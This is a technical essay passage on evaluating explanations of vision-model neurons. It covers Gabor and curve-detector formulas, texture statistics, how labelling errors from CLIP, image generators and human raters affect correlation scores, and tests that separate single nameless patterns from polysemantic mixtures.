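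The formula makes predictions that the word "striped" doesn't. Suppose that γ is 1 and the image contains stripes with the preferred spacing and phase, turned by an angle Δ from the preferred orientation. The response, as a share of the strongest one, is then very close to

exp(−8π² (σ/λ)² sin²(Δ/2)).

If the patch's width σ is half the stripe spacing, turning the stripes by 15 degrees leaves 71% of the response and turning them by 30 degrees leaves 27%. If σ equals the spacing, the same turns leave 26% and 0.5%. A wider patch therefore makes the neuron more selective for orientation, which few people would guess from the photographs that activate it most.

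Some neurons respond to stripes of the right orientation and spacing whatever their phase. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, recall the classic formula for these, the energy model, which adds up the squared outputs of filters that differ only in phase. With two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, it is

r = (Σ g₀ · I)² + (Σ g₉₀ · I)².

Shifting the stripes lowers one term and raises the other, so the total hardly changes. InceptionV1 has neurons like this in its early layers. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* calls them complex Gabor detectors.

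### Scoring a formula

When the explanation is a formula, a program can compute the concept vector by calculating r for every image, so nobody has to judge whether the stripes in a photograph are at 40 or 60 degrees. The table uses invented activations to compare the explanation "striped" with a Gabor function whose σ is half the spacing.

| Image | Neuron's activation | Gabor function | "striped" |
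|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes at the preferred angle | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1 |
| The same stripes turned 15° | 0.8 | 0.71 | 1 |
| The same stripes turned 30° | 0.2 | 0.27 | 1 |
| The same stripes turned 90° | 0 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Clear sky | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Face | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Correlation with the neuron | | 0.98 | 0.54 |

Correlation suits formulas well because it only requires them to match the activations up to a constant factor and offset.

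A Gabor function works on any photograph because it takes pixels as its input. Many tuning curves take other inputs, such as the angle and radius of a curve in the image. They can predict a neuron's response to a drawing because the experimenter chose the angle and radius. To apply them to a photograph, someone must first find the curve and measure it.

### Ten curve detectors

The most thorough study of this kind is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which examines ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. It aims to show that each neuron detects curves of a particular orientation, whatever their brightness, colour or texture.

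They started with photographs that activate one of the neurons and rotated them. Each neuron's activation rose and fell in a bell-shaped bump around its preferred angle, and as one neuron faded, the next became active. As a formula, the response of neuron k to a curve at angle θ is roughly

Rₖ(θ) ≈ A · exp(−(θ − θₖ)² / 2w²),

where w is the width of the bump. Only θₖ has to change from neuron to neuron, so a single formula covers the family and, unlike the word "curve", still tells its members apart.

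Next, Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves and varied their angle and radius. The best drawings pushed activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet images, and they resembled the synthetic images the researchers had optimised to activate the neuron. Plotted against angle and radius, each neuron's activations form a triangle, because tight curves activate it over a wider range of angles than nearly straight ones do. This makes sense because a tight curve contains lines in many directions, and a full circle contains every direction.

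The triangles have ragged, wispy edges. A barely visible change in angle or radius sometimes moves the activation by several standard deviations. The smooth formula misses this, and so would any description in words.

A neuron that tolerates almost any radius might be responding to many kinds of shapes with the right slant, so the researchers also drew angles made of two straight lines. These activated the neurons, most strongly when the angle came closest to the preferred curve. When the researchers rounded the corner in steps, the strongest activation rose with every step. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), which examines a concentric-circle detector in AlexNet, gives a reason why corners might partly activate arc detectors: the two sides of a corner have the same slant as the two ends of a matching arc.

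### Back to photographs

Drawings of curves can't show what else activates a neuron. For one of the ten neurons, 3b:379, Nick Cammarata therefore labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing their activations. The sample had a fixed number of patches from each range of activation. He labelled each patch as a curve at roughly the preferred angle, an imperfect curve, no curve, or an opposing curve, meaning one more than 45 degrees off. The labels separated well by activation, with clear curves highest, imperfect curves below them, and opposing curves lowest, where the weighted sum before ReLU is strongly negative.

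The results were less clear after weighting by how common each level of activation is. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases and strongly active in very few. With the weighting, most of the patches labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors, which is plausible. If one patch in 10,000 contained a clear curve and the labeller wrongly saw a curve in 1% of the others, there would be about a hundred false curves for every real one. For this reason, they didn't publish a precision-recall curve. Instead, they calculated how much of the neuron's total activation comes from each label. Curves and imperfect curves together supplied 55%. In the terms used earlier, this is recall weighted by activation. It doesn't measure how often a curve at the right angle fails to activate the neuron.

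For the other 45%, the researchers traced which neurons in the previous layer had caused the activation, and found subtle curves in many patches that had seemed to contain none. They suggest that 3b:379 may be better at spotting curves than people are. That could be true, but the claim that it responds to curves, including ones people can't see, is hard to disprove. A program that finds and measures curves independently of the network would be a better test.

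A neuron one layer later, 4a:406, shows how drawings can mislead. Its tuning plot resembles that of a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra activity at two other orientations. But the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. The drawings couldn't have revealed this because they showed only flat curves, without varying the tilt.

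### A detector written by hand

A curve formula must take pixels as input to be applied to photographs. *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape*, a model of human vision, builds a curve filter from three Gabor filters placed along a circle, each turned from the last by the same angle. Six sizes and thirteen turning angles (six in each direction, plus zero for a straight line) give 78 kinds of filter. One could run them on photographs and correlate their outputs with the activations of 3b:379.

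*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) uses InceptionV1's weights to explain how the network builds its curve detectors. The researchers then wrote a small program that sets a new network's weights on the same principles, without any training. Gabor filters feed into detectors of short lines, which feed into detectors of longer lines and slight curves, which feed into the final curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights lie along the shape that the next neuron should detect.

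The hand-written neurons respond to artificial curves much as the natural ones do, across a range of angles and radii. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood how the network detects plain curves. But the hand-written network was most likely to succeed on artificial curves, and the comparison consists of plots, with no correlation reported for photographs. The hand-written neurons also don't handle colour and texture as the natural ones do.

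According to Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, the researchers were also able to put hand-coded neurons into InceptionV1 and mostly recover its original performance. Nanda gives no figure and warns that image models are outside his expertise. He lists as an open problem how well one can hand-code curve detectors with colour and how much performance they recover. Recovered performance measures the neurons' effect on the model's output. To judge the explanation's accuracy, we would still need the correlation between natural and hand-coded neurons on ordinary photographs.

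### One curve for a whole family

The tuning plot of the ten neurons has two large gaps, angles at which none of them responds much. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer and tested their features with the same kind of artificial curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded at angles in the gaps. Gorton presents these as examples, not a systematic survey, but they show that synthetic stimuli work on SAE features as they do on neurons.

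Fel and colleagues repeated the sweep in 2026 with a different kind of autoencoder, which switches on whole blocks of directions together instead of single features. One block, with room for 16 dimensions, was active for curves at every angle. The angle determined where in the block's space the activity lay, and since a full turn brings back the original curve, the activity traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues broke this loop down into waves:

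m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (aₙ cos nθ + bₙ sin nθ).

The first wave repeats once per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variation in the block's activity as the angle of a curve changes. The second repeats twice and accounts for 18%, and the third repeats three times and accounts for 12%. Together, the three waves account for 89% of the variation, which makes them a far more precise description than any phrase.

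But the result is about a list of numbers, whereas a neuron explanation has to predict a single number. If researchers reduce the block to one number, its overall strength, the block is active for curves at any angle, and "curve" describes it better than it describes any of the ten neurons. Whether a pattern needs a formula can therefore depend on how researchers divide up a layer's activity.

Synthetic stimuli can also be much more complex than line drawings. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving an artificial sun around them and raising it from 15 to 90 degrees above the horizon. In DINOv3, the strength of one block followed the scene's measured brightness at every sun height, consistently across the objects. Photographs rarely show the light changing while everything else stays the same.

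### Texture statistics

A curve can be described by its angle and radius. For textures such as a weave or tree bark, one possible set of parameters comes from a model that Portilla and Simoncelli published in 2000. The model passes an image through Gabor-like filters at several orientations and scales, and computes summary statistics of the results. Some statistics measure how much of each orientation and spacing the image contains. Others measure how the filter outputs vary together, for instance whether strong vertical lines tend to occur next to strong horizontal ones. The standard form of the model uses 710 of these statistics.

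The model can also be used to generate images. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until they have the same statistics as a photograph of, say, a basket. The new image has the basket's texture, but its strands lie in different places. A simpler procedure matches only how much of each orientation and spacing the photograph contains, and it produces a cloudy pattern with no visible weave.

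Freeman and colleagues used both kinds of image in 2013 to compare two areas of the macaque cortex. On average, neurons in V1 responded about equally to the full textures and the cloudy patterns, while neurons in V2, the next area, typically responded more to the full textures. The responses of V2 neurons, unlike those of most V1 neurons, therefore depend on how lines of different orientations and sizes occur together.

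The same comparison could narrow down what a neuron detects when nobody can name the pattern. The table shows how to interpret the outcome for a neuron that responds to photographs of a certain weave.

| Responds to images with all the same statistics? | Responds to images with only the same orientations and spacings? | What the neuron depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The amount of each orientation and spacing |
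| Yes | No | How the lines occur together, wherever they lie |
| No | No | A particular arrangement, or a statistic that the model leaves out |

The statistics are averages over a whole image, but the highest value on a channel's map depends on one spot. A rare knot in the weave could therefore activate the channel in the photograph and be missing from the synthetic version. Measuring the map's average value instead of its highest, and generating several images from the same statistics, reduces this risk. Testing textures made from other photographs would also help, because a neuron that responds to every full texture isn't a detector of this weave.

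Lad and colleagues note that models built from layers of such filters explain how people perceive textures and how V4 neurons respond to natural videos. But researchers have to design each model by hand, and the designs don't transfer to neurons with other preferences.

### Guessing the parameters

A formula is only as good as its author's guess about which properties matter. The optimised images for the curve detectors unexpectedly contained small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues call this "combing" and offer several possible causes, including the spokes of wheels and the marks around clock faces, without settling on one. A family of drawings that varies only angle and radius would never have revealed combing. Combining methods helps because optimised images and photographs can suggest properties that drawings can then test one at a time.

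*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested AlexNet with the simple filled shapes that the same research group had earlier shown to monkeys. A formula that neuroscientists developed for V4 neurons also described some of AlexNet's neurons well. The formula is based on how sharply a shape's outline bends and where on the shape it does so. The AlexNet neurons it described well also responded to their preferred shape in different positions, as V4 neurons do.

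Software may do some of the guessing. Lad and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Tilbury and colleagues in which a system built on a language model discovered equations for orientation tuning. Today's models are much stronger, and direct matching gives them a clear target. They can propose a formula, calculate its correlation with the neuron on one set of images, revise it, and report the correlation on another set.

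### Formulas with too many numbers

Such a search would also increase the risk of overfitting, because a formula with enough free parameters can fit anything. Suppose someone predicts a neuron's activations on 1,000 images from the 710 texture statistics, with one adjustable weight for each. Even if the activations were random noise, the best-fitting weights would explain, on average, 710/999, or 71%, of their variation, a correlation of 0.84. On new images, the correlation would be about zero. Fel and colleagues faced a similar problem, because enough of their waves can reproduce any closed loop, so they compared their result with a random baseline.

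Testing a formula on new images can show that it fits only by luck, but not whether it helps anyone understand the neuron. A copy of the network, for instance, would predict every activation perfectly without making the neuron easier to understand. Digital twins of monkey neurons come close to this. They are accurate but opaque, which is why Lad and colleagues turned to language.

A formula with fewer parameters isn't necessarily easier to understand, though. The curve circuit has around 50,000 weights, yet a few sentences can describe how they are organized, largely because the same arrangement recurs at different angles. Olah and colleagues found such rotated copies throughout InceptionV1's early layers, including detectors of hatched textures that repeat every 90 degrees. The texture formula has only 710 weights, but they have no known organization that would allow such a short description.

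Researchers can measure whether a formula helps people. Participants could see a row of synthetic images with the response the formula predicts for each, then choose which of two new photographs activates the neuron more. If they did no better than people who had seen nine exemplars, the formula's extra precision would not help people, though a computer could still use it.

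## How far can the labels behind the score be trusted for textures and patterns?

A program can calculate a formula's concept vector directly from the pixels, but for a text explanation, a person or a model has to label each image according to whether the text applies. If this labeller can't detect the pattern, even a true explanation will get a low score, including under a good metric such as correlation.

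### How labelling errors lower a true explanation's score

Suppose every image either contains the pattern or doesn't. Let c be 1 for images that contain it and 0 for the others, let ℓ be the labeller's answer, and let a be the neuron's activation. The labeller's hit rate h is the share of images with the pattern that get the label. The false-alarm rate f is the share of images without the pattern that get the label.

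Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to the neuron. For example, among the images with the pattern, the labeller is no more likely to miss the ones that activate the neuron weakly. Activations and labels then vary together only because both depend on c. If the pattern raises the average activation by d and the average label by h − f, the covariance is

cov(a, ℓ) = d · (h − f) · var(c).

In the same way, cov(a, c) = d · var(c) and cov(ℓ, c) = (h − f) · var(c). A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so combining the three gives

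corr(a, ℓ) = corr(a, c) · corr(ℓ, c).

The observed correlation is the explanation's true correlation multiplied by the correlation between the labels and the truth. The second factor is a ceiling, because even a perfect explanation can't score higher. If the pattern is in a share γ of the images, and the labeller marks a share q = γh + (1 − γ)f of them, the ceiling is

corr(ℓ, c) = (h − f) · √(γ(1 − γ) / (q(1 − q))).

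If 100 of 10,000 images contain a fine weave, a labeller with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1% will mark 60 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900. With these labels, a perfect explanation has a correlation of only 0.47 with the neuron's activity and an F1 of about the same. The table shows the highest possible correlation for this labeller and three others.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Pattern in 10% of images | Pattern in 1% | Pattern in 0.1% |
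|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 87% | 13% | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

If a pattern appears in 1% of images, a false-alarm rate of 1% does slightly more damage than missing 40% of the images that contain it. For rarer patterns, false alarms matter far more than misses.

Labelling errors can also put explanations in the wrong order. The imaginary lattice neuron is active on 1% of images, and "patterned surface" has a true correlation of 0.70 with it. Patterned surfaces are easy for people and models to recognise, so we can assume a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. That gives a ceiling of 0.87 and a score of 0.70 × 0.87, or 0.61. The perfect explanation, "fine lattice", scores only 0.47 with the labeller from the first row of the table, so it ranks below "patterned surface". Noisy labels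 therefore favour vague, familiar phrases over precise ones that are hard to apply.

Textures also vary in strength. The multiplication rule still holds if the labeller's average answer increases linearly with the pattern's strength. Otherwise, it is an approximation.

### Errors that raise the score

The rule fails when the labelling errors are related to the neuron's activity. The observed correlation then has an extra term,

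corr(a, ℓ) = corr(a, c) · corr(ℓ, c) + E[cov(a, ℓ | c)] / (σ_a σ_ℓ),

where E[cov(a, ℓ | c)] is the average covariance that remains between activations and labels once we know whether the pattern is present. This term is positive if false alarms tend to fall on images that activate the neuron.

A neuron that responds to blue areas might be active on 200 of 10,000 images, including the dataset's only 20 underwater scenes. The explanation "underwater" is wrong, and its true correlation with the neuron is 0.31. But if the labeller marks every blue image as underwater, the observed correlation is 1. Labelling errors related to what activates the neuron can therefore make a wrong explanation look perfect, while unrelated errors only make a true explanation look worse.

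### Labels from CLIP

This example resembles a real case from *CLIP-Dissect*, which labels neurons with CLIP's help. The method has three steps:

1. CLIP turns every image in the probing dataset, and each of 20,000 common English words, into a vector. Multiplying an image's vector by a word's vector gives a number for how well they match, so every word gets a concept vector without anyone labelling anything.
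2. The network under study processes the same images, and the neuron's map is averaged for each image.
3. A similarity function compares the neuron's activations with each word's concept vector, and the neuron gets the best-matching word.

The similarity function uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and penalises words that also fit other neurons' images. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates, it correctly named 95% of the final-layer neurons in a ResNet-50. Cosine similarity across all images correctly named only 15.9%, although it passes both tests with missing and extra labels. Oikarinen and Weng, who developed the method, suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that don't activate the neuron. CLIP's scores for those images are mostly noise for the purpose of describing the neuron, so a metric that works with correct labels can fail with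 CLIP's.

The method in *CLIP-Dissect* ignores where in the image a neuron is active, and CLIP processes the image as a whole. According to the paper, this makes low-level concepts harder to detect. In the first layer of ResNet-152, the method correctly labelled several colour neurons, but it labelled one neuron "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" that probably detects blue. People who described the "underwater" neuron made the same mistake. The method entirely missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds.

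Another experiment shows how closely CLIP's errors can follow a neuron's activity. Oikarinen and Weng labelled final-layer neurons using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with no pictures of dogs or birds. The method still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. For example, it identified the little blue heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Every high score that CLIP gave these pictures for "little blue heron" was an error, but the neuron responded to the same pictures, presumably because of their colours and shapes. This overlap helped the method find the right name, but in an evaluation it would make "heron" look like a good description of pictures without any herons.

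### Colours, textures and slant

CLIP has particular difficulty naming white, grey and black. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) generated 440,000 images, each showing a single shape on a plain background, and had CLIP choose one of 11 colour words to complete "The color of the object is". CLIP was right 93% of the time when the shape had a colour such as red or green and the background was white, grey or black. When the shape was white, grey or black and the background had a colour such as red or green, CLIP was right less than 0.2% of the time and nearly always chose the background's colour.

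Written words had a similar effect. Arias and colleagues also showed CLIP colour names printed in a different colour on a white background. CLIP chose the named colour for 81% of the images and the colour of the letters for 17%.

These images are much simpler than photographs, and other versions of CLIP may do better. But the results are consistent with CLIP-Dissect's failure to identify the neuron for white backgrounds, and they suggest that CLIP would score an explanation such as "thin grey lines" unreliably. Early layers of CLIP's image encoder contain many neurons that respond to white, grey or black, so the failure probably arises later, when CLIP matches the image with words.

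More recent work on textures points to the same difference between what a model represents and what it can match with a phrase. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compared people's accuracy at picking the odd one out among textures with the representations in four models (VGG-19, CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT). Vision transformers matched human perception better than convolutional networks did. It is hard to tell whether the transformer design is the reason, because there were only four models and they also learned from different tasks. The result concerns how models represent images, so it is stronger support for using them to judge whether a new image resembles a set of exemplars than for using them to judge whether "finely woven" applies.

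Models can be bad at fine judgements about texture when they have to answer in words. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that vision-language models fail at judging slant from texture, which means working out how far a surface tilts away from the viewer from changes in its texture. An explanation of a texture neuron may require similar judgements about angle and spacing.

### Labels from image generators

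Generating the test images removes the need to recognise the pattern in them, because the prompt serves as the label. CoSy, an evaluation method by Kopf and colleagues, generates 50 images from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the explanation. It compares the neuron's average activation on each of these images with its average activation on ordinary photographs. The two scores are the inverse AUC and MAD, which is divided here by the standard deviation of the activations on the photographs.

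Kopf and colleagues checked the method on 50 final-layer neurons in each of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on inverse AUC, while random ones scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The neurons responded slightly more to generated images of their class than to real ones. Repeating the generation with ten random seeds for six classes hardly changed the scores.

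All of these checks used the names of objects, which image generators draw well, so they don't show that a generator can draw lines with a particular spacing. The prompt may even lead the generator to draw some textures at the wrong scale. A neuron that responds to fine mesh in the background of a photograph might not respond to a close-up, in which the holes are much larger.

Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that image generators may fail on abstract phrases such as "white objects", but argue that such a failure also points to a flaw in the explanation, which people should be able to understand. This argument is reasonable for vague phrases but less convincing for a precise description of a lattice, which a generator might get wrong even if a person could draw it with a ruler.

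The ordinary photographs count as examples without the pattern even if they contain it, and this puts a ceiling on CoSy's scores. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 1 whenever the pattern is present and 0 otherwise, that the explanation is perfect, and that the generator draws the pattern every time. If a share π of the photographs also contain the pattern, the scores are

inverse AUC = 1 − π/2 and MAD = √((1 − π)/π).

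| Photographs that contain the pattern | Inverse AUC | MAD, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one ImageNet class) | 0.9995 | 31.6 |
| 2% | 0.99 | 7.0 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 1.2 |

For one class out of a thousand, the missing labels make almost no difference to the inverse AUC. This agrees with another check by Kopf and colleagues, in which removing the correct class from the photographs left the inverse AUC of the class names unchanged. But a simple pattern such as a diagonal line may well be in 40% of photographs, in which case even a perfect explanation can't score above 0.80.

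These ceilings make it harder to compare layers. Kopf and colleagues found that scores in ResNet-18 were lower in earlier layers, more clearly on MAD than on inverse AUC, and concluded that existing methods explain early neurons less well. They may be right, since the methods often gave these neurons labels for complex objects. But if early neurons respond to more common patterns, their scores would be lower even with perfect explanations, and MAD would fall much more than inverse AUC.

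Missing labels distort metrics that depend on recall more than other metrics. Suppose an evaluation uses 50 generated images, labelled 1, and 950 photographs, all labelled 0 although 95 of them contain the pattern. A perfect explanation of the neuron then has an inverse AUC of 0.95, but a correlation of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.51. Correlation and F1 are therefore good choices only if someone also labels the photographs.

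### Searching for a label with an image generator

An image generator can also help write the explanation. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a phrase for a neuron, then generates five images from the phrase and records the neuron's average activation. Given the scores of earlier phrases, the language model proposes another one, for ten rounds. A final round tries a summary of the three best phrases, and the phrase with the highest activation overall becomes the explanation.

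The search starts from ten ImageNet classes: the five that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that in early layers this may sometimes make their method do worse than methods that start with words for colours and textures. Even so, their method was the only one of four whose average inverse AUC stayed above 0.8 in every layer they tested.

The comparison of layers uses only inverse AUC, which hardly penalises labels that are too narrow. The label "zebra" would get an excellent score for a neuron that responds to stripes, so the comparison can't show whether the search found labels outside its starting vocabulary.

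For late layers, Zaigrajew and colleagues also report the correlation between the neuron's activations and SigLIP's scores for how well the label fits each photograph. The table shows averages over six networks.

| Version of the method | Inverse AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best ImageNet class, without a search | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Full search, same generator as the evaluation | 0.95 | 0.047 |
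| Full search, different generator | 0.93 | 0.046 |

The search raises the inverse AUC but barely changes the correlation. Some of the gain in inverse AUC disappears when the search and the evaluation use different generators, while the correlation stays about the same. This may be because a generator adds its own style or typical background to the images it makes from a phrase, and the search selects phrases for which these additions activate the neuron. The same additions would then raise the score when the evaluation uses the same generator.

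The correlations are very low, and it is hard to tell how much of this is due to SigLIP. The crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues included a similar automated evaluation, which also used SigLIP as the judge and tested the same layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table compares the average correlations for three labelling methods, including INVERT, which chooses the dataset label with the best inverse AUC.

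| Labelling method | Oikarinen and colleagues | Zaigrajew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The scores differ by a factor of two to six, and the order of the methods is reversed. The two teams may have given the methods different candidate words or converted SigLIP's scores into concept vectors differently. A correlation based on a model's labels means little without details of how the researchers obtained them, even for neurons in late layers that mostly respond to objects.

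### Labels from people

People can recognise many patterns that models miss, but their time is expensive. Rare patterns seldom appear in random photographs, so researchers usually show raters just the images that most activate a neuron, even though this measures only recall.

Ratings of top images are also noisy. Oikarinen and Weng had crowdworkers rate from 1 to 5 how well *CLIP-Dissect*'s labels matched each neuron's ten most activating images. The labels averaged 3.57, but words chosen at random averaged 2.61. Ratings were highest in the first layer tested, probably because many neurons there respond to plain colours. They were lowest in the middle layers of both networks, where one would expect more complicated patterns.

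In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues measured rater error by having nine people label each of 300 images for five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard". The answers differed from the dataset's labels 13% of the time. If raters made both kinds of error at that rate on every image, a single rater's labels would give the ceilings in the last row of the earlier table, 0.21 for a pattern in 1% of images and 0.07 for one in 0.1%. But few people would see a lizard in a photo of an empty beach, so these ceilings are probably too low for lizards.

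Asking more people helps, especially if the evaluation takes into account how rare the pattern is. Oikarinen and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. With an error rate η, the odds that the pattern is present are

odds after the ratings = odds before × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes − no),

where "yes" and "no" stand for the number of each answer. With η at 13%, every "yes" multiplies the odds by 6.7 and every "no" divides them by 6.7. If the pattern is in 1% of images, a single "yes" leaves only a 6% probability that it is really there. Two raters who both say "yes" raise this to 31%, and three raise it to 75%. A simple average would count the image as a certain match in all three cases.

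The starting odds can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP's estimate for each image. Using SigLIP's estimates reduced the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy about fivefold, on top of the thirtyfold saving from importance sampling. Two people rated 90 images for each explanation at 0.4 cents per answer, or 72 cents per explanation. Evaluating 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations therefore cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 for the same accuracy without these two methods. In the test with five neurons, a budget of this size gave an estimate that was typically off by about 12% of the true correlation, or 16% without SigLIP's estimates.

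Saving ratings this way is risky for textures. The researchers allow SigLIP's estimates to go as low as 0.1%. If SigLIP doesn't recognise a weave and gives an image this minimum, two raters who both see the weave raise the probability to only 4%. It would take four unanimous raters to get above 50%, but the study used two. A low SigLIP estimate can therefore outweigh the ratings that were supposed to check it. Starting every image from the same probability avoids this but requires more ratings.

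Oikarinen and colleagues report their results with equal starting odds and with SigLIP's estimates, and Linear Explanations came first in both versions. For a vision transformer, its average correlation was 0.15 with equal starting odds and 0.24 with SigLIP's estimates. Some of this increase may come from less noise, and some from Linear Explanations having learned from SigLIP's labels.

Bayes' rule also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If a lattice covers a small area in the background, everyone may miss it, in which case adding raters won't help. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowdworkers often lack expert knowledge, which could favour simple descriptions over complex ones. Showing raters a few labelled examples of the pattern, or letting them zoom in, might help more than asking more people.

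### Measuring the ceiling

Before using a concept source to score explanations, researchers can test how accurately it labels a pattern. For example, they can build an artificial neuron whose pattern is known exactly, such as a Gabor function with a certain orientation and spacing. They then write a careful description of the stripes it prefers and have the concept source apply this description to ordinary photographs. If the labels correlate with the function's output at only 0.30, a score of 0.25 for a description of a similar real neuron is close to the best one can expect. Details missing from the description, such as the exact angle, also lower this limit.

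Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling recovers the true one, which would be 0.83 in this example, only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the neuron. The ceiling is also hard to measure for rare patterns. A labeller with a false-alarm rate of 1% will make about ten false alarms on 1,000 images without the pattern, but could easily make four or sixteen. For a pattern in 1% of images and a hit rate of 60%, that range would put the estimated ceiling anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60.

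## How can a single nameless pattern be told from a mixture of patterns?

A researcher may try dozens of short phrases on a neuron and find that none predicts its activity well, even with labels accurate enough to give a good phrase a high score. The neuron may respond to one pattern that has no name, to several unrelated things, or to no stable pattern. In the last case, nothing that people or a similarity measure can find in some of the neuron's images carries over to new ones, even though the network always gives the same image the same activation.

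### Two neurons with the same text scores

Suppose two neurons are each active on 20 images in a probing dataset of 1,000. One responds to a fine lattice, which appears on ten window screens and ten woven bags. The other responds to close-ups of cats and to bold stripes, and is active on ten images of each. The dataset contains 30 window screens, 30 woven bags, 30 cats and 30 striped objects.

| Neuron | Explanation | Images it fits | Of these, active | Correlation |
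|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | "patterned surface" | 120 | 20 | 0.39 |
| Lattice | "window screen" | 30 | 10 | 0.39 |
| Lattice | "window screen or woven bag" | 60 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Cats and stripes | "cat" | 30 | 10 | 0.39 |
| Cats and stripes | "stripes" | 30 | 10 | 0.39 |
| Cats and stripes | "cat or stripes" | 60 | 20 | 0.57 |

Joining two phrases with "or" helps explain a neuron that responds to a single nameless pattern as much as one that responds to a mixture, so it doesn't show which is which. For example, Mu and Andreas's formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looked like a mixture, although all three things have vertical rails.

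A better test is whether seeing one group of images helps people predict which images in the other group activate the neuron. People could look at the ten window screens that activate it, then see pairs of woven bags and choose the bag in each pair that does too. Anyone who has noticed the lattice can do this. Pictures of cats don't help anyone choose between two striped objects. Both images in a pair should show the same kind of object, so that nobody can answer by elimination. With ten pairs of bags and ten pairs of screens, someone who guesses gets 15 or more of the 20 right only 2% of the time.

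Failure is harder to interpret, because people may overlook a lattice that the neuron detects. Altering the images avoids this problem. Smoothing out the lattice should stop the lattice neuron from responding to screens and bags, and drawing the lattice on a plain wall should activate it. The other neuron should respond to a black cat and to a striped shirt without a cat. A tabby wouldn't settle the question because it is both a cat and striped. If tabbies are the only cats that activate the neuron, it may be detecting only stripes.

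| Test | Lattice | Cats and stripes | No stable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from one group predict activity in the other | Yes | No | No |
| Examples from all groups predict activity on new images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing a single property silences the neuron on all its images | Yes | No | No |

When a program makes the predictions, it can use a new image's average similarity to the exemplars or its similarity to the closest one. The closest match works better for a mixture. If half the exemplars are cats and half are striped, a new cat with a similarity of 0.8 to the cats and 0.2 to the striped ones has an average similarity of only 0.5, but its similarity to the closest exemplar is 0.8. Klindt and colleagues used the closest match in their version of the two-choice task.

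### Clarity and polysemanticity

These tests take time, so researchers have looked for quick measures that need no text. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take the images that activate a neuron most and crop each one to the part that matters for the activation. A model such as CLIP or DINOv2 then turns the crops into vectors v₁, …, vₙ. The neuron's clarity is the average cosine similarity between two different crops:

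clarity = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

To measure polysemanticity, a standard clustering method splits the vectors into two groups. If s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the vectors in each group, then

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(s₁, s₂).

Both measures depend on what the model treats as similar. The table shows the scores for the two imaginary neurons, each with two groups of ten images and invented similarities.

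| Neuron | Similarity within groups | Similarity between groups | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and stripes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Lattice, if the model notices the shared texture | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Lattice, if the model groups by object | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

If the model groups screens with screens and bags with bags, the lattice neuron gets the same scores as the mixture. Cropping helps by removing some of the object, but a close-up of a woven bag may still look more like other bags than like a screen.

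The measures can also go wrong when the model's similarity scores are accurate. If cats activate a neuron somewhat more strongly than stripes do, its top 30 images in a large dataset may all show cats, and the neuron will look perfectly clear. Conversely, one stray image can form its own cluster. With the similarities in the first row, 29 cats and one striped shirt would have a clarity of 0.76 but a polysemanticity of 0.78, slightly higher than an even mixture would have.

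Dreyer and colleagues compared their measures with human judgements of ImageNet example images in separate studies, with more than 218 participants in total, and found correlations above 0.74. In a related task, participants saw sets of images from three neurons and had to pick the odd one out. The computed similarities often did better than the participants, though Dreyer and colleagues note that paid online workers have an incentive to rush.

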